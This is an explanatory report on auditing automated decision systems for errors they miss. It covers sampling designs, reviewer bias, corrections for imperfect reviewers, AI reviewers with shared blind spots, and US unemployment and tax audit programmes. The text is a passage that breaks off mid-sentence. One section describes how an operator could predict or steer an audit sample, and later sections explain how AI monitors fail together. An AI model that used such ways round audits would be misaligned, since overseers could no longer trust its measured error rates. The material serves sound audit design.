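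The manager's 1,000 reviews near the threshold can still help the agency decide whether to lower it. If they contain 60 misses, the miss rate in that band is between about 4.6% and 7.7%. Lowering the threshold to include the whole band would send another 80,000 decisions a year to caseworkers, who would find about 4,800 errors. Recall would rise from 44% to 70%. But caseworkers would have five times as many cases, and only one in 17 of the new ones would contain an error, compared with two in five now. The agency could also divide the band into narrower ones, in case most of the errors are in the 20,000 decisions closest to the threshold. Banks, including U.S. Bank, have used this kind of test on software that flags suspected money laundering.

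The test measures total misses poorly because it doesn't cover the 900,000 unflagged decisions outside the band. If the agency assumed that the band contained every miss, it would estimate recall at 63%. If it applied the band's 6% miss rate to all unflagged decisions, it would estimate 58,800 misses and recall of 12%. The true recall in this example is 44%.

Errors far below the threshold may also differ from those just under it. A model may give a low score to a claim that contains an error because it never learned to recognise that type of error. The £100 overpayment in the example record scored only 0.31, so below-threshold testing would not have found it.

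Once the agency has used a sample to choose a new threshold, it needs a fresh sample to measure how well that threshold works. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), which identifies newspaper articles with a dictionary of search terms, applies this rule to revisions of its dictionary. A dictionary chosen because it did well on one sample will look better on that sample than it really is. The paper also describes its 120 near-miss articles as too few for a useful estimate of recall.

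### Weighting the sample by risk

Instead of dividing decisions into a few strata, the agency can give each decision its own inclusion probability. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Each day it estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a policy. The weight of each item is:

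w = Cᵛ(sᵞ + ε)

C is the number of views and s is a risk score from the company's safety models. Raising ν gives views more influence, and raising γ does the same for the score. The small number ε gives even an item with a very low score some chance of selection. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so an item with twice the views has twice the weight. A language model then judges the sampled items, and the estimator divides each finding by the item's chance of selection.

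For the same number of judgements, the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times across three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual levels confidential, so outsiders can't check how precise its published estimates are.

The risk score does not have to be accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made it less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the score can widen them more. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising γ to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. But at 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few unlikely selections had very large weights.

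Pinterest tracks this danger with the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is each sampled item's weight in the estimate. If 99 reviewed decisions each have a weight of 10 and one has a weight of 1,000, the 100 reviews are about as informative as four with equal weights.

### Finding unpaid tax and estimating the total

An organisation with few reviewers may object that random reviews take time away from finding errors. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has this problem. It uses most of its audits to recover unpaid tax, but also audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

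Their method, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows each year:

1. A model predicts how much tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. The program can reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.
3. It sorts the returns into bins with similar predictions.
4. For each remaining audit, it picks a bin at random, with better odds for bins with high predictions, then picks a return at random from that bin.
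5. Auditors' findings go into a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total, and the model learns from them.

The researchers treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population and used each method to select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The table shows the best settings they found. Bias is the average error of the estimate, and spread is its standard deviation, both as percentages of the true figure.

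| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that recovered under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

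The steadier version of adaptive bins recovered more than three times as much as random audits. It recovered 7% less than auditing the cases with the highest predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. Its estimates had almost no bias, but their spread was 1.7 times that of estimates from random audits.

A single estimate from adaptive bins could therefore easily be wrong by a quarter. The second method in the table, which used a model to estimate the total, was usually closer to the truth. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes because they are not guaranteed to be unbiased. Their argument is stronger for large samples. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of audits, 15,000 audits would reduce it from 24.5% to about 5%, while the model's bias might remain. Choosing between the methods is harder for an agency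 that can review only a few hundred decisions.

The benefits agency reviews 20,000 flagged cases a year, so 1,500 random reviews would add 7.5% to its caseload. It probably doesn't need to merge the two sets of reviews.

### Stopping early

If the agency only wants to know whether the miss rate is below 1%, a sequential design can save money by letting it stop reviewing as soon as it has an answer. For example, it could plan to stop after 299 reviews without a miss. But suppose reviewers find a miss at number 120 and the manager tells them to start counting again. If the manager keeps restarting the count, a clean run of 299 will eventually turn up even if the miss rate is exactly 1%. This would take about 1,900 reviews on average, and the agency would then wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%.

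To avoid this, the agency can decide in advance how often it will check the results. With three planned checks, it could give each one a third of the 5% risk of false reassurance. The first check would then need 408 clean reviews instead of 299.

The agency could also keep reviewing decisions until it has found a fixed number of misses, but it would then have to estimate the miss rate differently. If it stops at the 15th miss, on the 1,500th review, the unbiased estimate of the miss rate is 14/1,499 rather than 15/1,500. This lowers the estimated total from 9,800 misses to about 9,150.

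Lawyers reviewing documents have to decide when they can stop reading. Software usually puts the most promising documents first, so relevant ones become scarcer as the review goes on. In the insulin-pricing case, the parties disagreed about both the stopping rule and the sample, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025).

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a rule that ends the review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found. A review that had found 10,000 relevant documents would stop after 14,399. The 2,399 comes from the supposed 2% sample that Grossman and Cormack criticise, and the formula does not depend on the total number of documents. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a method that estimates how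 many relevant documents remain and stops when recall appears high enough. Its cautious version uses the 95% interval instead of the best estimate. Both rules determine when to end a search, and a separate random sample would still be useful for checking what the search missed.

### Releasing a few flagged cases

If a system blocks flagged payments, its operator can estimate how many of them were harmless by letting a few through at random, as Qu and colleagues' e-commerce platform does.

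Suppose a bank's model blocks 10,000 payments a month and the bank releases 200 of them as a test. If 120 turn out to be genuine, then about 60% of all the blocked payments were genuine, with an interval from 53% to 67%. That is roughly 6,000 genuine payments blocked each month. The other 80 released payments were fraudulent, and at an average of £300 each, the test cost £24,000.

The bank could reduce the cost by giving large payments a smaller chance of release and weighting the released ones more heavily to compensate. If it never releases payments over £1,000, the result applies only to payments of £1,000 or less. Cancelling releases that look suspicious would also bias the result, because the remaining payments would include a smaller share of fraud than the blocked payments as a whole. Some flagged cases, such as posts that may contain a credible threat, are too dangerous to release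 at all. For these, a platform can have a person judge a random sample of removals instead.

### Rare harms, sudden faults and small groups

Suppose ten unflagged decisions a year leave someone with no income at all. A simple random sample would need about 250,000 reviews to have a 95% chance of including even one of them. Grossman and Cormack conclude that sampling can't provide a reasonable estimate for something this rare. The agency could instead search all 980,000 records for a warning sign, such as two consecutive months without a payment, and review every case it finds. This search would miss any case without that sign.

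Measuring recall for one rare type of error is just as demanding. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which checks records of AI agents for rule violations, calculates that 100 confirmed violations would measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If one decision in 1,000 contains the error, finding 100 examples would take about 100,000 random reviews.

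Errors can also cluster in time. If a faulty model update adds 1,000 misses in one week, it affects about 5% of that week's 18,800 unflagged decisions. A sample of 1,500 spread evenly over the year would include about 29 decisions from that week. There is a one in five chance that it would catch none of the new misses, and one or two would not look unusual. Reviewing an extra 300 decisions from the week after each update would find about 16 of these misses. The agency would have to treat these weeks as separate strata, or the extra reviews would distort the annual estimate.

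Some organisations save effort by reviewing whole batches, such as 100 decisions from each of 15 nights. If decisions made on the same night tend to share faults, these batches provide less information than 1,500 decisions selected separately. To account for this, statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions in each batch and ρ measures how alike decisions in the same batch are. If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, and the 1,500 reviews provide about as much information as 250 separately selected ones.

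An agency-wide miss rate can hide a problem in a small group. If 2% of claims come from people who use an interpreter, a random sample of 1,500 claims will include about 30 of theirs. Even if reviewers find no misses in those 30, the result is still consistent with a miss rate of 9.5% for that group. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people checked 31 answers that an AI judge had not flagged and found no missed errors, but the paper still gives an upper limit of about 10% for the miss rate.

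The agency would need a larger sample from the group to compare it with other claimants. With 500 reviews from the group and 500 from other claimants, and miss rates of 3% and 1%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points, just enough to show that the group fares worse.

### Samples the operator can predict or steer

The calculations assume that the people and software making the decisions don't know which ones the auditor will check. If the auditor takes every 200th decision, an operator could send those cases to a caseworker first, and the sample would make the system look much better than it is. A fixed list of test dates has the same weakness.

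The agency can prevent this by closing the list of decisions before anyone can know the selection:

1. At the end of the month, the agency sends its external auditor a checkpoint of all the records, including which decisions were unflagged.
2. The auditor then takes a random number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the result of the next public lottery.
3. A program joins that number to each decision number and computes a hash of the result.
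4. The 125 unflagged decisions with the lowest hashes form the month's sample.

Anyone who has the list and the lottery result can repeat the draw. The same method can produce a risk-weighted sample. Dobi and colleagues give each item the key −ln(U)/w, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and w is the item's weight, and keep the items with the smallest keys. The agency could compute U from the hash.

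Risk-weighting gives the operator another opportunity to influence the sample, because the operator's own model usually supplies the scores. If the model gives a whole class of bad decisions very low scores, the estimate is still right on average, but most samples will contain none of those decisions and a few will contain one with a very large weight. A minimum inclusion probability reduces this problem, and the auditor, not the operator, should set it.

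An operator can also skew the sample after the draw by replacing cases whose files are missing or difficult to judge. Those cases are more likely than most to contain errors. The agency should keep them in the sample and report how much they could change the estimate. If 30 of the 1,500 decisions remain unresolved and the rest contain 15 misses, the estimated total is 9,800 misses if all 30 were right and 29,400 if all 30 were wrong.

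## Judging the sampled decisions

A reviewer makes a reference judgement on each sampled decision, and the agency compares the software's decision with it. The estimates of misses so far depend on these judgements being correct. When only one unflagged decision in a hundred is wrong, even careful reviewers can report nearly twice as many misses as there are, because they mistakenly judge a few of the many correct decisions to be wrong.

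### What counts as wrong

The agency should write its criteria before anyone opens a file. For payments, the criteria would specify which version of the rules applies, the largest difference reviewers can ignore, and what to do if a document is missing. Two reviewers can try the criteria on 30 old cases and rewrite any they interpreted differently.

The review form needs a category for every kind of error. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI system that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 114 of 220 conversations, the model's notes described a fault in the customer's cart or in the order confirmation step. The model scored 113 of these faults under brand voice because the form had no category for them.

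Reviewers also need to know which evidence to use. In the example record, the £700 payment was right on the evidence of 9 March but £100 too high once the employer had corrected the earnings in April. The reviewer should first judge whether the software decided correctly on the evidence it had, then look at the later evidence and judge whether the claimant received the right amount. The first judgement helps to find faults in the software, and the second also covers errors caused by bad data. Every case needs the same cut-off for later evidence, such as 90 days after the decision. Otherwise January's decisions will look worse than November's because employers have had longer to correct the earnings.

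Some questions have no single right answer, such as whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites research showing that people's disagreements about what a text means are systematic rather than random. A majority vote would turn a 51–49 split into a right answer and a wrong one. The agency could instead let reviewers mark a decision as arguable, and publish a range. With 15 clear misses and 12 arguable ones in a sample of 1,500, the estimate would range from 9,800 misses, counting only the clear ones, to about 17,600, counting both.

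### Hiding the machine's answer

A reviewer who knows that a case raised no flag may assume that it is probably fine. The agency can prevent this as follows:

1. Someone who will not judge the cases removes the score, the threshold, the flag results, the outcome and any caseworker's notes from each file.
2. That person shuffles the 1,500 unflagged decisions together with 300 flagged ones. Since 40% of flagged decisions are wrong, reviewers will meet an error about once in 13 cases instead of once in 100, which should help them stay alert.
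3. The reviewer works out the correct payment and saves it. Only then does the form show what the agency's software decided.
4. A second reviewer judges every reported miss and a random tenth of the other cases, without knowing that anyone has judged them before.
5. A third person settles disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. The agency keeps all the original answers.

The random tenth in step 4 matters because rechecking only the reported misses can remove errors from the count but can't add any that the first reviewer overlooked. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations against a shared codebook, without seeing the AI's scores. One person found 15 defects. The other found nine, including eight of those 15, and so overlooked nearly half of what the first person found.

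The two agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%, but much of this was agreement that nothing was wrong. Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement was 74%, so κ was 0.61. The adjustment matters even more for the agency, because two reviewers who each marked a random 1% of decisions as misses would agree 98% of the time.

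### How much the machine's answer sways people

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do this reliably. Green also notes that official guidance often warns against relying too heavily on the algorithm's advice. The policies concern people who help make a decision, but an auditor who sees the software's answer is in a similar position.

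Researchers sometimes bias their own checks by showing labellers an AI's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people labelled one AI system's recommendations on a form that displayed a second AI's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this pulls labellers towards the verdict, which would make the second AI look more accurate than it is.

The agency can't tell from any of this how strongly its own reviewers would be swayed. To find out, it could give them 200 old cases with known errors and show the software's "no flag" result with a random half. If reviewers found 90 of the 100 errors without it and 75 of the 100 with it, the difference would be too large to put down to chance.

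Hiding the system's answer from reviewers does not completely remove the system's influence. Engstrom and Ho give the example of Insight, a US Social Security Administration tool that looks for errors in draft disability decisions. Staff who have used it for years may learn to look for the errors it flags and overlook others. Engstrom and Ho suggest including reviewers with substantial experience from before the system arrived, though this will become harder as those people retire.

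### Reserving some cases for people

Blind review can show how often the system is wrong, but not whether people would do better. Engstrom and Ho propose testing that through prospective benchmarking, in which an agency randomly reserves some new cases for people to decide without the system. The Social Security Administration could switch off Insight for a random set of cases, and the patent office could do the same with its trademark search tool. The comparison continues after launch, so it can reveal whether a system gets worse as claimants or the rules change. It also keeps staff in practice and gives the agency a standard to hold contractors to when it can't inspect their software.

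People make mistakes too, so a disagreement between a person and the software does not show which was wrong. The agency has to make reference judgements for both the cases decided with the system and those decided without it. Suppose 1% of payments end up wrong with the system and 2% without it. With 1,500 cases in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, which barely excludes zero. The comparison would take 1,500 full human decisions and 3,000 reviews.

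The people who make the decisions may also care about the result of the comparison. Engstrom and Ho point out that staff who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the reserved cases, while supporters of the system may put in less effort. They suggest that staff work in teams, which makes it harder to skew the comparison deliberately.

According to Engstrom and Ho, the main drawback is that the reserved cases go without the system's benefits. They consider this a strong objection only when an agency has already shown that the system works well, which agencies have rarely done. A claimant might object instead that two people with identical circumstances could receive different amounts, or one could wait weeks longer, because of a lottery, even though the law sets the payment and neither of them agreed to take part in an experiment.

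For payments, the agency can largely meet this objection by having the caseworker and the software decide the same reserved case separately. The agency pays on time, then corrects the payment if the two decisions differ and a reviewer finds the payment wrong. The lottery then affects only whose claim gets a second look, not the rules that apply or the amount a person is entitled to.

This is harder to arrange for investigations, because an agency can't investigate the same firm both with and without a risk score and keep the two inquiries separate. A lottery still seems defensible there while nobody knows whether the score works, provided the agency ends the comparison once one method proves clearly worse.

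### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose the true miss rate is 1%. Reviewers catch 90% of misses, which is their sensitivity, and correctly pass 99% of sound decisions, which is their specificity. They will report:

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0189, or 1.89%

The agency would estimate 18,500 misses instead of 9,800, and more than half of the decisions its reviewers judged to be misses would be sound. If the true rate were 10% instead of 1%, the same reviewers would report 9.9%. Their mistakes distort the estimate much more when misses are rare, because at a rate of 1% there are 99 sound decisions to misjudge for every miss.

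Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the agency this gives (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 / 0.89, which is 1%.

In practice the agency has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases whose right answer it already knows. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

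[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate from n reviews and θ is the corrected rate. Specificity, q₀, is estimated from m₀ decisions known to be sound, and sensitivity, q₁, from m₁ known misses. With 1,500 reviews, 1,000 sound decisions and 100 misses, the corrected estimate is 1%, with a 95% margin of about one percentage point either way. With perfect reviewers, the margin would have been half a point. Uncertainty about specificity contributes about a hundred times as much to the variance as uncertainty about sensitivity, so when the agency measures reviewers' accuracy, it should spend most of its effort on cases known to be sound.

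The correction fails when the reported rate is close to the rate at which reviewers wrongly mark sound decisions as errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses an AI classifier that wrongly marked three of 94 negative cases (3.2%) as positive. If the classifier reports a rate below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative result, which the paper replaces with zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity figure was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

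It also becomes unstable when reviewers do little better than guess, because the denominator approaches zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the variance grows with the inverse square of the denominator, so the margin roughly doubles if the denominator falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Fiedler also shows that accuracy measured on one set of cases may not hold for another. When an AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The agency would have this problem if it measured sensitivity on errors that the flag had caught, since those may be easier to recognise than errors the flag missed.

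The second reviews in step 4 are a simpler remedy. In 1,500 cases, the first reviewers would report about 28 misses, but about 15 of those would be sound decisions. If the agency counted only misses that two reviewers found independently, it would report a rate of 0.82%, which is slightly below the true rate of 1% but much closer to it than 1.89% is.

### Extending the sample with an AI reviewer

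An AI reviewer could read all 980,000 unflagged decisions, which no human team could do. It will make mistakes, but the agency can measure them by having people judge some of the same cases. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) mentions a medical version, in which an algorithm infers a diagnosis from every patient's record and people read only a few of the charts.

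Suppose the AI reviewer has the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It marks about 18,500 decisions as misses, and nearly half of those are misses. The other 961,500 contain about 980 misses. The agency could have people judge 350 decisions from the first group and 1,150 from the second. If people judge correctly, this gives a margin of about 2,000 misses either way, compared with 4,900 for a simple random sample. But reviewers can expect to find only one miss in the sample from the second group, and it would count as 836 misses in the estimate.

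If the agency has already judged a simple random sample, it can use prediction-powered inference:

estimate = H + λ(A − a)

Here H is the share of the sample that people judged to be misses, a is the share of the same sample that the AI marked, and A is the share it marked among all 980,000 decisions. λ sets the weight given to the AI's verdicts. Suppose people find 15 misses in a sample of 1,500, or 1%, while the AI marks 33 of the 1,500, or 2.2%, compared with 1.89% of all decisions. By chance, the sample contains a larger share of suspicious-looking cases than the full set, so 1% is probably a little high. With the best λ, about 0.48 here, the estimate falls to 0.85%, or about 8,300 misses.

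*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the original version of this method, in which λ is 1, is identical to a survey formula from 1976. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average however bad the AI is, but a poor choice of λ can make it less precise. With λ at 1, the estimate would be slightly less precise than if the agency had ignored the AI.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) finds that the share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and AI scores. For this AI reviewer the correlation is 0.65, so it saves about 42% of the human reviews. If it marked 5% of sound decisions as wrong instead of 1%, it would save only 13%. At that 5% rate, it would save 72% if half of all decisions were wrong.

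Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the AI reviewer is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human work. This limit applies to the agency, because 99% of its unflagged decisions are right and the AI reviewer's verdicts are right 98.9% of the time. The paper also warns against relying on how often an AI agrees with people. An AI that passed every decision would agree with perfect reviewers 99% of the time and find no misses.

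The choice between the two corrections depends on where the human judgements come from. Fiedler found that prediction-powered inference works better when the AI reviewer is weak. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the miss rate has changed since people judged the cases, as long as the AI's sensitivity and specificity have not. An agency with a fresh random sample should therefore use prediction-powered inference, but it can't use last year's sample in place of a fresh one.

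### How accurate AI reviewers have been

Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. Using human judgements to correct any of the seven gave a less precise result than using the same number of human judgements alone. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to matching that precision than weaker models did, and on an easier benchmark even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help.

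Zhang and colleagues compared the automated check with full human review in the coffee-ordering system. The check caught two of nine recurring faults in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. Its reported failure rate in the second batch was zero, so the Rogan–Gladen correction could not recover the true rate. Much of the failure came from the check's design rather than the model's reading of the conversations, because the program that passed or failed each one never used the model's scores.

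An AI reviewer may also disregard the agency's written criteria. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most AI judges kept their verdict on a large majority of samples after receiving new context. If benefit rules change in April, the agency should test whether its AI reviewer's verdicts change too.

### When the reviewer shares the system's blind spots

It would be cheaper to drop the human sample and let a second model check the first. This would work only if the two models made different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

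p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The agency's flag misses 55% of all wrong decisions. If an AI reviewer missed 20% of all wrong decisions and its errors were unrelated to the flag's, it would overlook about 2,000 of the 9,800 that the flag missed. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found between models of the same family in one set of tests, it would overlook about 3,200.

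Choosing a model from another developer helps only modestly. In the same tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation to 0.26, at which the agency's reviewer would still overlook about 2,900. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal activity.

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't solve the problem either, because they tend to make the same errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. Kohli calculates that the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judge configurations were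 worth about 2.6 independent votes. Newer models should make fewer errors, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar errors.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no human labels. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models mark both claims as true, they share at least one error. But the check can't distinguish two models that both mark only the false claim as true from two models that are right.

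Blind spots shared by the flag and the AI reviewer do much less damage when people judge a random sample. If the AI reviewer overlooked every miss that the flag had overlooked, its verdicts would be almost uninformative, λ would fall to about zero, and the estimate would depend on the sample that people judged. Without that sample, the agency would have no way to discover the misses.

Human reviewers can also all miss the same error if they see only the evidence the software used. Anyone who worked from the tax authority's March file would have approved the £700 payment. The agency should ask employers directly to confirm the earnings for part of the sample.

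## What random review has found in practice

The benefits agency is invented, but several real organisations check cases that nobody had flagged, complained about or suspected. People made many of the decisions in these cases, alone or with software. The auditors still faced the agency's problem, because nobody had reviewed most of the decisions.

### US unemployment payments

A federal regulation, 20 CFR Part 602, requires US states to check random samples of their unemployment insurance decisions. The programme is called Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM), and only the US Virgin Islands is exempt. In *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits*, Vroman dates the random audits of payments to 1987.

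The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives the current sample sizes. The ten states with the smallest workloads each sample about seven payments a week, or 360 a year, and the others each sample nine a week, or 480 a year. The national total is about 24,000 payments a year, according to the department's *UI Payment Integrity*.

Investigators who are independent of the original decision then question the claimant, the employers and sometimes third parties such as unions. For the 2020 edition of the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary*, they completed interviews with 87% of claimants and settled the other cases from records and other people's accounts. Because they collect new evidence, they can find errors that could not be found from the original file alone, such as the employer's wrong earnings figure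 in the example claim.

In fiscal 2025, states paid out $37.7 billion. The U.S. Department of Labor estimates that 13.14% of this, or $4.95 billion, was improper, counting both overpayments and underpayments. The department could not tell whether another 1.7%, about $650 million, was paid correctly, and it reports that amount separately.

Other programmes count missing paperwork as error. CMS (2026), the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid, estimates that 6.55% of traditional Medicare payments were improper in fiscal 2025, and warns that this does not measure fraud. KFF's *A Look at the Medicaid Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM) Program* puts the Medicaid rate at 6.1% and attributes 77.2% of those improper payments to insufficient documentation. Without those payments, Medicaid's rate would be about 1.4%. Some of the undocumented payments were probably wrong too, so the true share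 of wrong payments lies between the two figures. Comparing error rates across programmes therefore requires knowing how each one counts missing documents.

BAM has not brought the error rate down for long. Federal law requires a rate below 10%, and the national rate has met that limit in only three of the 22 years since 2004. The lowest rate, 9.17%, is for 2020, when the department suspended sampling from April to June because of the pandemic. States paid $64.36 billion in those three months, about three-quarters of the year's total, and $20.45 billion in the other nine. The department still applied the rate from the nine sampled months to the whole amount when it estimated the year's errors in dollars.

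BAM also excludes temporary benefit programmes, so the department had to use a separate one-off review to estimate the error rate for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered people outside the regular scheme. The estimate was 18.53%. An organisation that builds a new payment system in a hurry should add the system's decisions to the sampling list on the first day, because in the early months nobody yet knows how it fails.

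### Claims that states refused

Auditing payments does not detect people who were wrongly refused payment. Ten years after the payment audits began, the Labor Department did not routinely measure wrongful refusals. It tried measuring them in five states in 1997–98, and states now sample refusals every year under the same regulation as the payment audits.

States draw their samples of denied unemployment claims from three lists, one for each type of denial, with at least 150 cases a year from each. A monetary denial means the worker had not earned enough or worked enough hours to qualify. A separation denial concerns the reason for losing the job, such as quitting or misconduct. Nonseparation denials cover most other grounds, including failing to look for work or to report on time. Investigators examine only the ground on which the state refused the claim.

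*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, sets out the U.S. Department of Labor's results for 2023. The department has since released a 2024 edition, which is listed on its *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page.

| Type of refusal | Refusals reviewed | Wrongful | Of the wrongful: normal procedure could not detect the error | Of the wrongful: state found the issue but took the wrong action | Of the wrongful: state had already put it right |
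|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 7,469 | 11.26% | 45% | 11% | 13% |
| Separation | 7,719 | 11.05% | 21% | 50% | 2% |
| Nonseparation | 7,726 | 12.94% | 38% | 33% | 10% |

Applied to all refusals that year, these rates imply about 161,000 wrongful monetary denials and 427,000 wrongful nonseparation denials, though some people may have received more than one. The last column shows that the great majority of wrongful refusals still stood when investigators reached them, even though every refused claimant could appeal, which supports the earlier argument about complaints. The U.S. Department of Labor reports that in the five-state pilot, the states' own corrections had removed nearly 31% of wrongful monetary denials but lowered the error rates for the other two types by only about one percentage point each.

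In half of the wrongful separation denials, the state had identified the right issue but decided it wrongly, so better detection would not have helped those workers. Wrongful monetary denials have a different cause, which is clearest in Georgia, where 35% of monetary denials were wrongful and incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors. For instance, an employer who treats a worker as a self-employed contractor reports no wages, so the state concludes that the worker earned nothing. Normal procedure could not have detected 73% of the wrongful denials. An auditor who recalculated each claim from Georgia's own wage file would have upheld most of these denials.

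A review form should separate a faulty procedure from a wrong result, as California's figures show. In 2023, 97% of the state's monetary denials contained an error, but only 26% were wrongful. In most of the other faulty denials, the state had mishandled a second test, based on a different period of earnings, that the worker would have failed anyway.

The national samples are large enough to give fairly steady figures, but the samples for individual states are not. If a state wrongly refuses 12% of claims, a sample of 150 gives a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points. Georgia's 35% is based on 146 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 43%. The department publishes 95% intervals for both payments and refusals, and warns against ranking states, because a state with stricter or more complicated rules has more opportunities to make errors.

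Where the law allows, states must correct the errors that investigators find. In Georgia, more than a quarter of the wrongful refusals could not lead to payment, which O'Rourke attributes to rules that make a decision final after a certain time. Other workers lost payments because they stopped submitting weekly claims after the state refused them, and states pay only for weeks claimed. The samples have also influenced policy. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) argues for clearer forms partly by using the samples to show that wrongful separation denials rose from 7.6% in 2002 to 12.4% in 2022.

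Overpayments still get more attention than wrongful refusals. The 10% limit applies only to improper payments, so it doesn't cover refusals, and BAM doesn't put a dollar value on them. The old pilot estimated that wrongful refusals might cost workers more than 3% of all regular state benefits, which would be over $1.1 billion at 2025 levels. That ratio comes from five states in the 1990s, so the dollar figure is only a rough guide.

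### Random tax audits and the choice of whom to audit

The IRS runs its random audits through its National Research Program, which draws a stratified random sample of returns. Examiners check each return almost line by line. These audits made up about 2% of all audits for 2014. The IRS chose the rest, called operational audits, using rules, risk scores or an examiner's judgement. No statute sets a sample size for the whole programme, but the federal law on measuring improper payments effectively sets a minimum for returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers.

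*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used these audits to explain why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The researchers first established this disparity using 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,627 operational audits of them. Because the IRS does not record race, they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability bᵢ that the person is Black, and compared audit rates in two ways.

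The first method divides each return between the two groups. A return with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer's return and 0.3 of someone else's. With Yᵢ equal to 1 for an audited return and 0 otherwise, the estimated gap is:

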